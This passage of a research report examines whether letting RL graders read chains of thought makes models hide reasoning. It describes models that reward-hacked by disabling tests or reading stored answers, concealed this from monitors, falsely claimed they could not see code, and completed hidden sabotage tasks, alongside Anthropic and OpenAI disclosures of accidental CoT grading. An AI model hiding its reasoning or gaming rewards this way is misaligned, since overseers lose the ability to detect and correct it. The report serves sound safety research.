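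Researchers are also developing reward models to grade whole trajectories, and *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) introduces a benchmark for them. The benchmark uses trajectories from models including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1, along with altered versions that GPT-5 made through minimal edits. The paper tests both specialised reward models and general models such as GPT-5. In the login example, a minimal edit might change "confirmed the cause" to "found a likely cause". Both messages sound plausible, so a grader could identify the accurate one only by checking the record of what the agent did.

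### Teachers that score every token

Both *GLM-5* and *DeepSeek-V4* end their training with a method that has no grader in the usual sense. In on-policy distillation, the student model makes an attempt, and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token in the same context. *GLM-5* uses the advantage

A = log [ π_teacher(token | context) / π_student(token | context) ].

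Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.10 to the word that begins its doubt at step 3. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the advantage is log(0.5), or −0.69, and training makes the word less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.20, the advantage is +0.69. The formula also applies to thinking tokens, so the student learns to think and act more like its teacher.

DeepSeek compares the full range of possible next tokens at each position and uses more than ten teachers, each trained with reinforcement learning for a particular field. The teachers' graders can therefore influence the final model's thinking even though they never score its attempts. An outsider would need to know what graders were shown during every teacher's training to know what shaped that thinking.

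### The case for grading intermediate thinking

Proponents of step-by-step rewards point out that credit is hard to assign in a long task. MiniMax notes that a trajectory may run to 192,000 tokens and contain thousands of actions, and argues that a single reward at the end cannot show which actions helped. Hu and colleagues list credit assignment over long chains of tool calls as an unsolved problem in the field.

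If a useful thought raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, and the reward is a pass or fail at the end, it takes about 800 attempts with the thought and 800 without it before the difference in success rates reaches two standard errors. A grader that identified the thought as useful could reward it in the first attempt.

He and colleagues add that early errors spoil the feedback on later steps. If an agent misunderstands the task at step 1, it learns little from a failure at step 40 about the quality of steps 2 to 39. Catching the mistake when it occurs would preserve that information, and mistakes often appear first in the agent's thinking. In the login example, a grader could see from the thinking at step 1 that the agent was considering only one possible cause, before any action had gone wrong.

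Readability is another argument. An outcome reward doesn't depend on anyone else understanding the chain of thought, so a model may drift into mixed languages or disordered notes that still help it solve problems. MiniMax lists an interpretable reasoning trace as an advantage of interleaved thinking because it makes an agent easier to debug. A penalty for mixing languages helps keep the trace readable, which would also help a human monitor.

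Not all of these arguments require a grader to judge what the thinking means. Better credit assignment requires more frequent feedback, which *DeepTool* gets from actions, Xie and colleagues get from partial answers, and *Clearing the FoG* gets from retrieved evidence. Judging the thinking itself adds the most information when an agent reasons for a long time before doing anything a grader could check. To keep the thinking readable, a language-detection program can penalise a switch from English to Chinese without favouring confidence over doubt. A judge that rewards "good reasoning" is not restricted to detecting language and could penalise a correct but unwelcome thought.

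A critic lets training assign credit more finely without another grader. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the eventual reward from the text so far. If the prediction jumps after a step, the algorithm can give that step more credit. The critic normally processes the thinking with the rest of the text, but it learns to predict the grader's score and has no separate standard for good reasoning. Its errors can still push the thinking in the wrong direction. The report argues for PPO on the grounds that it is harder to separate good work from an accidentally high reward without a critic.

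Frequent rewards also give a model more to exploit. Xie and colleagues had to make their partial-answer reward conditional on the final answer, and Moonshot phases out its rewards for parallel work. Xie and colleagues also object that process reward models, which score each reasoning step, often require many human-labeled examples, and that training them complicates the whole procedure. Safety researchers worry more that a model graded on its thinking may learn to hide what a monitor needs to read.

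### What the published methods leave out

The table compares how much each description reveals about the grader's access to thinking during training.

| Source | Main source of reward | Grader's access to thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Answer at the last step | None in the published formula |
| *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* | Judge's scores for the final report | None described |
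| He and colleagues | Similarity to an expert's action | Format only |
| Xie and colleagues | Partial and final answers | Format only |
| *Think with Extra-Image* | Answer, format and a model judge | Judge reads the thinking |
| *The MiniMax-M2 Series* | Task success, speed and process rewards | Apparently some, for process rewards |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Verification of the task's result, with a length penalty | Token count; access to content not specified |
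| *DeepSeek-V4* | Programs, tests and the model as its own judge | Not specified for the judge |
| *GLM-5* | Judges, reward models and other evaluation systems | Not specified for the judges |

Smaller research projects tend to define the grader's input exactly, through a formula or a printed set of instructions. Reports on large general-purpose models name the types of grader but give less detail about what each one receives, perhaps because a large developer may use hundreds of graders with different inputs. As a result, readers can't tell whether graders saw the thinking of the models people actually use when those models were trained.

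A phrase such as "trajectory-level reward" describes what the reward applies to and may not indicate what the grader sees. In Zhou and colleagues' formula, for example, the reward applies to the whole trajectory but depends only on the final answer.

A developer that says its grader does not receive thinking blocks would still need to explain whether the grader sees reasoning in code comments, notes and tool arguments, or the progress updates that some models write for users. If the agent delegates work, the same question applies to the other agents' thinking, which the orchestrator may never have read. Developers would also need to publish the reward weights. MiniMax does not give values for α and β, so readers cannot tell whether its process reward is a minor correction or a major part of what the model learns.

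## Experiments on rewarding and penalising reasoning

In March 2025, OpenAI published the first clear evidence that agents can learn to hide cheating from a grader that reads their thinking. Other researchers have since seen the same behaviour in smaller models. They have also found that thinking can become less informative when no grader reads it, and that some ways of rewarding thinking can make it more informative.

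### Penalising coding agents for planning to cheat

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues, describes training a reasoning model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini. In each task, the agent had to make all the unit tests pass in a partly written code repository. It alternated between thinking and actions such as viewing or editing files, much like the agent in the login example. Sometimes it passed the tests by cheating. In one attempt, it planned in its thinking to add a function that would skip every test, and then added it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the developer did not intend.

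The researchers prompted another model, GPT-4o, to watch for such hacks. At first, its verdicts had no effect on the reward. A monitor that read both the agent's thinking and its actions caught far more hacks than one that read only the actions, and it missed almost none of the hacks that the actions-only monitor caught.

They then made the monitor part of the reward. If m is 1 when the monitor flags an attempt and 0 otherwise, the reward has roughly the form

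R = R_tests − c · m(r_1, …, r_T),

where c is the size of the penalty. For this experiment, the monitor read only the thinking, r_1 to r_T, because the researchers wanted to study supervision of the chain of thought in isolation.

The penalised agent cheated less than an agent trained without the penalty, and it solved more tasks honestly. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of it. In one attempt, the agent thought through possible causes of a failing test without clearly stating a plan to cheat, then replaced the test's check with a statement that does nothing.

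The agent could avoid the penalty by changing its thinking but not its behaviour, as with the judge that rejected contradictions in the login example. OpenAI notes that the agent could hack in this way only because the monitor did not see its actions, which clearly showed the disabled check. The experiment therefore does not show how much an agent would hide from a grader that reads the full trajectory.

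OpenAI recommends against putting strong pressure on the chains of thought of frontier models. It found that light pressure can make models more capable and better behaved, but warns that developers will find it hard to tell when a model has started to hide its intentions.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, saw the same pattern in a much smaller Qwen model that gave single responses. They trained it on hard mathematics problems with a faulty checker that accepted any negative number as correct. The reward also depended on a monitor's verdict on the model's thinking. The model learned to write a genuine-looking attempt at the problem and then answer with a negative number.

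In a second paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to pass visible tests on short programming problems while evading a monitor. They then picked a version that often failed hidden tests and concealed this in its thinking. The monitor caught only 1.4% of its hacks. Because they chose this version for its concealment, the result shows how thoroughly a model can hide its hacks but doesn't measure how often models learn to hide them.

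### Spillover from the visible output

A developer can remove this direct pressure by hiding the thinking from the grader, but rewards on the output may still change the thinking. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025), a research note, tested for this effect in Qwen3-4B.

In a single-response task, the model read which objects activated a detector and worked out whether a new object would activate it. It then gave its answer with a short explanation, and lost reward each time the explanation contained the word "detector". The word also became rarer in the thinking, which no grader read, and in some runs it disappeared from the thinking entirely.

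In the other task, the model worked over several steps in a computer terminal to find the size of the largest island in a grid and submit it to a checking program. The researchers had added a random number to the stored answer, so an honest solution always failed. The model could succeed only by reading the stored answer in the program's code or changing the program. It also wrote a short explanation of each command. When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" in these explanations, the phrase almost vanished from the model's thinking as well. The model kept reading the stored answer, typically calling it "the answer" instead, and succeeded as often as before.

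A penalty on one phrase may simply make that phrase less likely everywhere, so the researchers also tried a judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which penalised explanations revealing that the model was reading the program's code. The judge saw neither the thinking nor the commands, yet the thinking mentioned the code less and less. When the researchers applied the judge to the thinking, only to measure it, the penalty it gave fell from about 0.32 to 0.13 in runs of 10,000 attempts, and to 0.05 in a single run of 40,000. The success rate was 93.8% without the penalty, 82.6% with it in the shorter runs, and 87% in the longer run. In most attempts, the model claimed in its explanation that it could not see the code, although it read the code in the same step.

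The research note proposes two mechanisms:

- **Parametric spillover:** Because of the shared weights, a model that learns to make its output look good may write all its text that way.
- **Conditional spillover:** If innocent-looking thinking tends to lead to innocent-looking output, the reward reinforces that thinking.

The second mechanism is the indirect pressure that the policy gradient puts on thinking. To isolate it, split the reward into R_task, for completing the task, and R_style, for how the explanation looks. Let g_think and g_out be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the thinking and the output. The usual update is

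(R_task + R_style) · g_think + (R_task + R_style) · g_out.

R_style multiplies g_think even though the judge never read the thinking. In the discussion below the note, one of the researchers proposes removing that term:

R_task · g_think + (R_task + R_style) · g_out.

The thinking then gets credit only for completing the task. This would block conditional spillover but not parametric spillover.

To address parametric spillover, the researchers trained two models together, a "mind" that wrote the thinking and a "face" that wrote the output. On the detector task, this sometimes kept the word in the thinking, but results varied widely between runs. The mind still received the full reward, so conditional spillover could continue. They had not yet tested the two remedies together. Using two models also made the terminal runs with the judge about 30% longer.

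Readers of the note raised several objections. The hack was easy enough that the model may have needed little or no reasoning to carry it out. The sabotaged task rewarded only hacking, and the penalty targeted honest descriptions of the hack. A model as small as Qwen3-4B may also barely distinguish its thinking from its output, in which case larger models might show less spillover. The researchers replied that both word penalties had worked on the first attempt, though they had tried several prompts for the judge.

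The model in these experiments left things out or renamed them, but it did not develop a code for reasoning in secret. Such a code would be a greater threat to monitoring on tasks that require written reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) leaves open whether pressure on the output could lead to encoded reasoning.

The terminal task resembles ordinary agent training because each command followed fresh thinking and came with a note about its purpose. Claude's progress updates are similar notes, so a developer who rewarded them for sounding reassuring could create the same incentive. As with the judge's preference for confident messages, keeping earlier thinking in context would let a penalty on one step's explanation also affect the thinking from earlier steps. Removing R_style from the thinking's update would prevent this, but earlier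 explanations also stay in context, and their wording may influence later thinking.

### Hacks that the thinking never mentions

A model can learn to cheat without mentioning it even if no part of the reward penalises mentioning it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open-weight models on single-response tasks. For each task, they trained one version on a reward that matched the instructions and another on a flawed reward. The reward depended only on the output. The table gives the range across the three models.

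| Task | What the flawed reward favoured | Responses that hacked | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Follow an instruction within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Compare two responses that people rated equally | Preferring the one from Gemini to the one from Claude | 93% to 100% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Solve a programming problem | Passing some tests but not all | 59% to 67% | 0.00 to 0.27 |

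The monitor read the prompt and the thinking. A score of 1 meant that it caught every hack caused by the flawed reward and raised no false alarms. On average, it flagged 18% of the hacks. On the first task, the models planned in their thinking to stay within the word limit, then wrote up to three times the limit. On the programming task, the thinking in some runs shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which gave the monitor nothing to assess.

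A likely reason is that the models get no extra reward for admitting in their thinking that they are exceeding the limit. Yan and Hewitt observed that the models mostly discussed the instructions in the prompt. Removing the word limit from the prompt meant that the prompt no longer contradicted the reward, but the average score barely changed (0.19 compared with 0.21). A stronger monitor helped only where the thinking contained clues, such as a long list of topics to cover.

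The programming reward is less realistic than the others because a fully correct solution receives no reward. In real training, incomplete tests would usually reward both correct solutions and hacks.

Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy that developers can use without knowing what the flaw is. After a first training run, another model compares responses that earned different rewards and writes eight guesses about what the reward favours. The developer adds each guess to the untrained model's prompt and keeps the one that increases its reward the most. In a second run, the prompt includes this guess for half of the attempts at each problem, but the trainer updates the model as if the guess had not been there. The model thus learns to mention the rewarded behaviour in its thinking without being prompted to. The average score rose from 0.13 to 0.37. The hack rate fell only from 87% to 79%, so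 the remedy mostly made hacks easier to detect. It also caused false alarms about models trained on the correct reward, particularly on the comparison task.

Thinking can also lead a monitor to accept a bad answer. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, rewarded Llama 3 8B for behaviour such as complying with harmful requests or always recommending the safer of two options. They then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training progressed, the model more often broke the principles and justified doing so in its thinking. When shown the thinking, a monitor of the same size increasingly approved answers that it had correctly rejected without it. The thinking misled a stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in at most two of about 60 test cases.

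These were also single responses, but the finding matters for any judge that grades an agent, because giving a judge more to read does not always make it more accurate. In the login example, a weak judge that reads a confident argument for the diagnosis might accept the claim that the agent confirmed the cause, even though the order of events contradicts it.

### Staying close to the starting model

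Many training methods include a penalty that holds a model near its starting behaviour. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For each token the model writes, the penalty is on average

β · log [ π_θ(token | context) / π_ref(token | context) ],

where π_ref is the reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength. Suppose β is 0.02 and training has raised the probability of a word that announces a hack from 0.05 to 0.5. Writing that word then costs 0.02 × log(10), or about 0.05. The cost applies to thinking tokens even if no grader ever reads them.

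If the model can cheat without reasoning about it, mentioning the hack brings no reward and incurs this penalty. Preliminary experiments in 2026 support this account. Researchers told open-weight models about flaws in a programming environment and asked them not to exploit them, then trained the models on problems they could almost never solve honestly. OLMo-3-32B learned to cheat with or without the penalty. In all three pairs of runs, the model trained with the penalty was less likely to mention the cheating in its thinking. Applying the penalty only to the output tokens roughly halved the rate of unmentioned cheating.

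The hacks were simple and few, and a language model judged whether the thinking mentioned them, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. For agents, a KL penalty would act on the thinking at every step, unless the agent needed to reason about a hack to carry it out. Distillation from a teacher model puts similar token-by-token pressure on thinking. A developer could truthfully state that its graders never read the chain of thought even if a KL or distillation term was shaping it.

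### More reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does not always make thinking less informative. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced 13 evaluations of monitorability, some with tools and some without. They test whether a monitor can tell, for example, if a hint changed the model's answer, which steps the model took to solve a problem, or if the model hacked a reward. Over two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. OpenAI cautions that it studied only two runs and that much larger ones could have a different effect.

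Models that thought for longer were usually easier to monitor. A smaller model that thought for longer could nearly match a larger model that thought briefly, while revealing more about its behaviour. OpenAI calls the extra compute this requires a monitorability tax.

Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", also helped. The researchers kept the original thinking in context, and the model's thinking about the question often revealed more than its answer did. The login agent might likewise recall its doubt if the user asked how it knew the cause. OpenAI did not compare this with deleting the earlier thinking, so it is unknown how much keeping it helped.

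A model that can control what it writes in its thinking might also hide its reasoning on purpose. OpenAI's 2026 paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether 13 models would follow instructions about their thinking, such as avoiding a certain word or using only lowercase letters. The tasks included exam questions, function calling and software bugs. Compliance ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%, and rose slightly when the models were told that someone was monitoring their thinking. Larger models had more control, but longer thinking and more reinforcement learning reduced it. One 7-billion-parameter OLMo model lost more than nine-tenths of its control during training on mathematics.

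This inability may come partly from a habit of starting to think in the same way each time. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B begin their thinking with "Okay" more than 99% of the time when given no instructions about it. A model that has to write in capitals breaks the rule with its first word if it starts this way. Blocking the usual opening words raised average compliance from 7.8% to 25.4% for Qwen and from 2.9% to 22.5% for OLMo. Adding an example of compliant thinking raised it further, to 49.0% and 37.4%.

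The ability to leave something out is the kind of control that matters most for monitoring. Across twelve models, those that were good at adding text or changing its style were, if anything, worse at avoiding words. The ability to suppress text was sometimes associated with lower monitorability, while other kinds of control were mostly associated with higher monitorability. A single controllability score can therefore hide the ability that would help a model evade a monitor. A model can also fail every test of deliberate control but still learn to omit something when rewarded for doing so, as Qwen3-4B did with the phrase "ground truth".

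### The dispute over shaping reasoning

Some researchers want to avoid rewarding or penalising the chain of thought at all. The strongest evidence for this view comes from experiments on OpenAI's coding agents. If users need to see presentable reasoning, OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise or clean it up, which puts no training pressure on the original reasoning.

Others defend limited shaping, such as penalising words used in strange ways or favouring reasoning that considers the developer's written rules. They prefer gentle training early on, when the model knows less about its situation. Korbak and colleagues also think it plausible that supervising the reasoning could make models much safer, and that a developer might then reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability.

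The coding experiment does not settle whether shaping reasoning for legibility is safe. It penalised thoughts about cheating while the tests still rewarded cheating, so the agent got the most reward by cheating silently. A penalty for switching languages doesn't conflict with the task reward in this way, because an agent can describe a hack in plain English. Yan and Hewitt cite a 2026 study by Kaufmann and colleagues that found hidden reasoning when a reward on the thinking conflicted with the reward on the output. A reward for "well-structured" reasoning, such as MiniMax's, could create that conflict if its grader treats an admission of doubt as poor structure.

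Even a reward that seems neutral can remove information from a model's thinking. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to answer science questions with less thinking. A judge rated from 0 to 4 how completely and clearly the thinking accounted for the answer. After 200 training steps, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on one set of science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics. These are small losses on single responses, but they came from a penalty that ignored what the thinking said. DeepSeek's length penalty is broadly similar.

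A grader may also misjudge which reasoning steps matter, even when the reasoning is legible. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured a step's importance by how much including it changed the expected reward over many continuations, then trained a model to predict that importance from the text. Training improved the predictions considerably for incorrect responses, but for correct ones they remained far from the best achievable. A judge that rewards steps that look important would therefore often reward the wrong ones. This weakens the case for step-by-step rewards on thinking, although a penalty for unreadable text does not require judging which steps matter.

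The best evidence for shaping comes from rewards that make thinking more informative about the output. Anwar and colleagues reward the mutual information between the two, meaning how much the thinking helps to predict the output. For a prompt x, the model produces n attempts, each with thinking z_i and output o_i. The reward for attempt i, before an adjustment for length, is

log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log [ (1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k) ].

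The first term is high if the output is likely given its own thinking. The second subtracts how likely the same output is, on average, given the thinking from each of the attempts. In an invented example, a final message has a probability of 0.8 after its own thinking and of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the thinking from three other attempts. The average of all four is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. Generic thinking that fits any of the outputs equally well would get a reward of zero.

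In the second paper, a version of this reward that focuses on the least informative thinking partly undid the hiding in the Qwen model. The monitor's detection rate rose from 1.4% to 37.4% of hacks, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. When the model was rewarded for longer thinking instead, detection rose only to 3.9%. The method also limits how much the model's output can differ from the original model's output after the same thinking, which discourages the model from giving words private meanings. Without that limit, detection reached 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 20.1%.

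This training doesn't use a judge to score thoughts as good or bad, so the model isn't trained to please a particular monitor. But the reward favours thinking that predicts the output, which may not be the thinking that caused it. Anwar and colleagues point out that a justification written after the model has settled on its answer could also earn the reward. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the hacks.

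*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) directly rewards a model for disclosing what influenced its answer. The researchers add something to a prompt that may influence the model. In one call, a judge reads only the answer and checks whether it matches what the influence would produce. In another, a judge reads only the thinking and checks whether it openly cites the influence as a reason for the answer. The model earns 4 if both are true, −2 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. Because the second call leaves out the answer, the judge can't infer disclosure from it. But since a model that follows the influence and admits it earns 4, while one that resists it earns 0, the reward also teaches the model to be influenced unless another part of training corrects for this.

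Both approaches show, at least in small experiments, that a reward applied to thinking can make it more useful to a monitor. They do not show that a developer can safely reward thinking for looking harmless. Keeping graders away from the thinking does not guarantee monitorability either. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* argues that people inside and outside AI companies should not focus too narrowly on this safeguard, because spillover and training on older models' outputs could plausibly matter more than a small amount of accidental grading.

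### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained agents on the same task while varying what the grader saw. OpenAI compared training with a penalty based only on thinking to training without a penalty, and the terminal experiment did the same for a penalty based only on explanations. The two experiments involved different models, tasks and kinds of cheating, so their results cannot show whether basing the penalty on thinking or on explanations does more damage.

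A direct comparison would train several copies of one model on the same coding tasks, with the same opportunities to cheat, and vary only what the grader reads.

| Grader view | How a cheating agent could avoid a penalty without stopping |
|---|---|
| Explanations to the user | Leave the cheating out of the explanations |
| Thinking only | Leave the cheating out of the thinking |
| Actions and results | Choose a hack that looks like honest work |
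| Full trajectory | Choose such a hack and keep it out of the thinking |

Hidden tests would measure how often each agent cheated, and a monitor not used in training would measure how much the agent's thinking revealed. The researchers would also have to record how often each grader imposed its penalty. A grader that reads more may catch and penalise more cheating, so an agent might hide more because it is penalised more often rather than because the grader reads more.

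Each condition would need several runs because scores can vary widely between them. In Yan and Hewitt's programming task, the monitor's score for one model averaged 0.27 over three runs, with a standard deviation just as large. Running every condition both with earlier thinking kept and with it deleted would test whether keeping it exposes more of the thinking to indirect pressure. With four views, two retention rules and three runs of each combination, the experiment would take 24 training runs, which is feasible for a small model but expensive for a large one.

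OpenAI came closest to testing how grader access to reasoning affects a released model. It reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant after discovering that graders had accidentally seen some reasoning, and found no change in the model's monitorability score. Redwood Research warns that such a score could miss a rare but important loss. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of affected attempts and training taught it not to, the average score would barely change. An experiment on what graders see would therefore need to plant rare admissions before training and count how many remain afterwards.

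## What companies have disclosed about graders seeing reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to keep their models' thinking away from graders during training, and both have disclosed that some graders received it by mistake. The disclosures show roughly how much training each error affected, but leave considerable doubt about how it changed the models.

### Declared policies

The fullest policy statement is in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a small group of customers in April 2026. Anthropic writes that it does not train against monitors that read chains of thought or activations (the numbers inside a network as it runs), with two exceptions. First, a technical error let reward code read the thinking in some of Mythos Preview's training tasks. Second, some of the examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to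 imitate examples, came from earlier models' transcripts, and Anthropic filtered these with tools that could read the thinking.

A filter gives no reward, but it affects which thoughts the new model learns to imitate. Like the judge that rejected contradictions, a filter that rejects every transcript whose thinking mentions cheating would still accept those in which the agent cheated without mentioning it. Transcripts from earlier models can also pass on those models' habits. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview learned partly from earlier models, which had learned from even older ones, and that models further back in this chain had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

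Anthropic also says it doesn't train directly against its other monitors and audits, although it acts on what they find. When an audit finds a problem, Anthropic builds a small, fixed evaluation that reproduces it and uses this to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a different source, and Anthropic keeps the original audit out of this process as a final check. This should weaken the selection pressure from monitors that Korbak and colleagues described. Some pressure remains because Anthropic still fixes only the problems it can detect.

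When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its system card (the document that describes a model and its safety tests) lacked the assurance about chains of thought that Anthropic had given for Claude Haiku 4.5 a month earlier. On December 5, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the card stating that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought, so the omission had not reflected a change of policy. But the next Opus model showed that having the policy did not guarantee that Anthropic followed it.

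After its experiment with coding agents, OpenAI recommended against putting strong pressure on the chains of thought of frontier models. In 2025 it told METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, that GPT-5 had faced no direct training pressure to hide or obfuscate misaligned reasoning. This assurance does not rule out that a grader read the thinking. A developer could truthfully say the same about a model whose judge rewarded orderly reasoning, since nobody would have intended the judge to make the model hide anything.

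As of October 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI had not said publicly whether they trained against chains of thought. The technical reports on MiniMax-M2, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 also leave much of this unspecified.

### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6

In Anthropic's earliest disclosed case, graders had access to the model's thinking during the training of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The cause seems to have been unclear priorities. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, writes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic seems not to have decided clearly whether it wanted to avoid this. Anthropic disclosed the case in a pilot report on risks from its models. It gave METR access to the passages redacted from the public version (Anthropic, 2025), and Redwood credits Anthropic and METR with clearing up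 what had happened.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, disclosed a technical error. According to Redwood Research, the error exposed the model's thinking to graders in fewer than 0.01% of training samples, most of them near the end of training. Redwood considers it plausible that even so few samples affected the model, since the last stage of training can influence behaviour disproportionately.

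### Reward code that read Mythos Preview's thinking

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much larger error. The reward code could read the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at training tasks). The affected environments covered graphical computer use, office work, and a small set of STEM tasks. The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so two separate errors of this kind affected Opus 4.6.

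Reward code can receive thinking without using it. For example, a program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the correct total would return the same score with or without the thinking. But Anthropic reports that in some of the affected environments, the code included preference models, which are reward models trained on people's preferences. Anything in a preference model's input can affect its score, including a confident or hesitant tone, so in those cases the reward could put direct pressure on the thinking.

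Some of the exposed text was probably thinking between tool calls, because an agent using a graphical interface has to click, type and look at the screen many times in one task. Anthropic counts whole episodes and does not count this thinking separately. The share of episodes affected may therefore differ considerably from the share of thinking exposed. For example, if each affected episode contained five times as much thinking as an unaffected one, the 8% of episodes would contain about 30% of all the thinking in training.

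Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason without writing the reasoning down and its ability to keep a secret while working on a task. It tested secret-keeping with SHADE-Arena, in which an agent has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. When Mythos Preview wrote long chains of thought, it succeeded undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what it writes in its thinking. Mythos Preview was also much more capable overall than its predecessors, so the increase may have had nothing to do with the error.

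In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's thinking on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well. This suggests that the original wording carried no hidden information, at least in mathematics. The test could not show whether the model had learned to leave things out of its thinking, because a paraphrase would leave them out too.

Anthropic relies only partly on Mythos Preview's thinking to assess the model's safety. The company has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete and accurate account of its reasoning. It makes the weaker claim that Mythos Preview can't reason about a subject through a long series of dependent steps without writing about it. If the model leaves a subject out of its thinking, it has to handle that subject within the computation for each token, which limits how elaborate a hidden plan can be.

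Redwood makes a similar distinction between the necessity of writing a thought, when the model couldn't complete the task otherwise, and the propensity to write it when the model could do without. It thinks that training against the chain of thought mostly reduces the propensity. The doubt at step 3 of the login example could be lost this way, because the agent can run the test and write its report without mentioning that the cause is unconfirmed. Even slight pressure against such remarks could remove them without making the agent worse at the task. A complicated plan for sabotaging the code would be harder to leave out of the reasoning.

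### Redwood's criticism of Anthropic

Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after the first error in Opus 4.6. It speculates that many teams were building training environments in parallel, that any of them could expose the thinking by mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. Looking at the exact input to the reward function in 100 random samples would probably have revealed the larger error. Redwood estimates that noticing it in the 4.6 models should have taken a few hours, and that a process for catching most faulty environments before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

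If a share p of episodes is exposed, the chance that n random samples include at least one exposed episode is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The estimate for 100 samples can be checked by setting n = 100.

| Share of episodes exposed | Chance of finding one in 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| 0.1% | 10% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

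Random sampling would almost certainly have found the error that affected Mythos Preview, if the reviewer knew that the grader's input should not include thinking. It would almost certainly have missed the small error late in Opus 4.6's training. Because these errors are in the code of particular environments, a developer would do better to inspect a few episodes from every environment, including rarely used ones. Redwood also suggests paying extra attention to the most influential stages of training.

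Redwood's wider concern is that a company that can expose the thinking to graders for several models in a row without noticing may also accidentally train on other things it meant to reserve for testing, and then trust safety tests that are no longer very informative. Redwood expects these mistakes to become more likely as companies hand more development work to AI systems. It also concedes that protecting the chain of thought was not a top priority for Anthropic, because its risk assessments relied little on it, and that the errors may not represent how carefully the company does its other safety work.

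Redwood also doesn't regard accidental exposure as the main influence on Claude's thinking. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind the criticism, guesses that Claude models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible. He attributes this mostly to spillover, because he thinks Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its thinking and its output. If he is right, most of the problem would remain even if every faulty environment were fixed.

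The same post praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' thinking free of such pressure. OpenAI's own disclosure came soon afterwards.

### OpenAI's accidental grading

OpenAI found its errors by building a system that detects when graders receive chains of thought and applying it to past training runs. Language model judges had received the thinking of several models that OpenAI later released. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories. Redwood Research reviewed a draft of OpenAI's account, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions.

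OpenAI gave two main reasons to believe monitors could still rely on the thinking. It found no easily measured difference between the rewards given by judges that could read the thinking and those given by judges that could not. Its monitorability score also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. The rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant's training supported this, but OpenAI did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

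Redwood accepts this as moderately strong evidence, because a large effect would have been visible, but explains how both checks could have missed a small one. OpenAI measured ordinary variation in the scores by how often two judges without access to the thinking agreed when their prompts differed slightly. It then had to judge whether access changed the scores by more than that. If those two judges disagreed on, say, 3% of attempts, the comparison couldn't detect a judge whose score depended on the thinking in 1% of attempts.

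An effect of that size might still matter because the training runs are so large. OpenAI keeps their scale confidential, but Redwood supposes that one might involve ten trillion tokens. The affected grader would then have scored 150 billion of them, and if seeing the thinking changed 1% of its scores, that would affect 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood considers it plausible that even a tiny fraction of such a run contains more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on how quickly training damages monitorability.

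To compare a weak influence in a long run with a strong influence in a short one, Redwood assumes that the effects scale in proportion. Let σ_thinking be the standard deviation of the part of the reward that depends on the thinking, and σ_total the standard deviation of the whole reward. If

σ_thinking / σ_total = 1/10,000,

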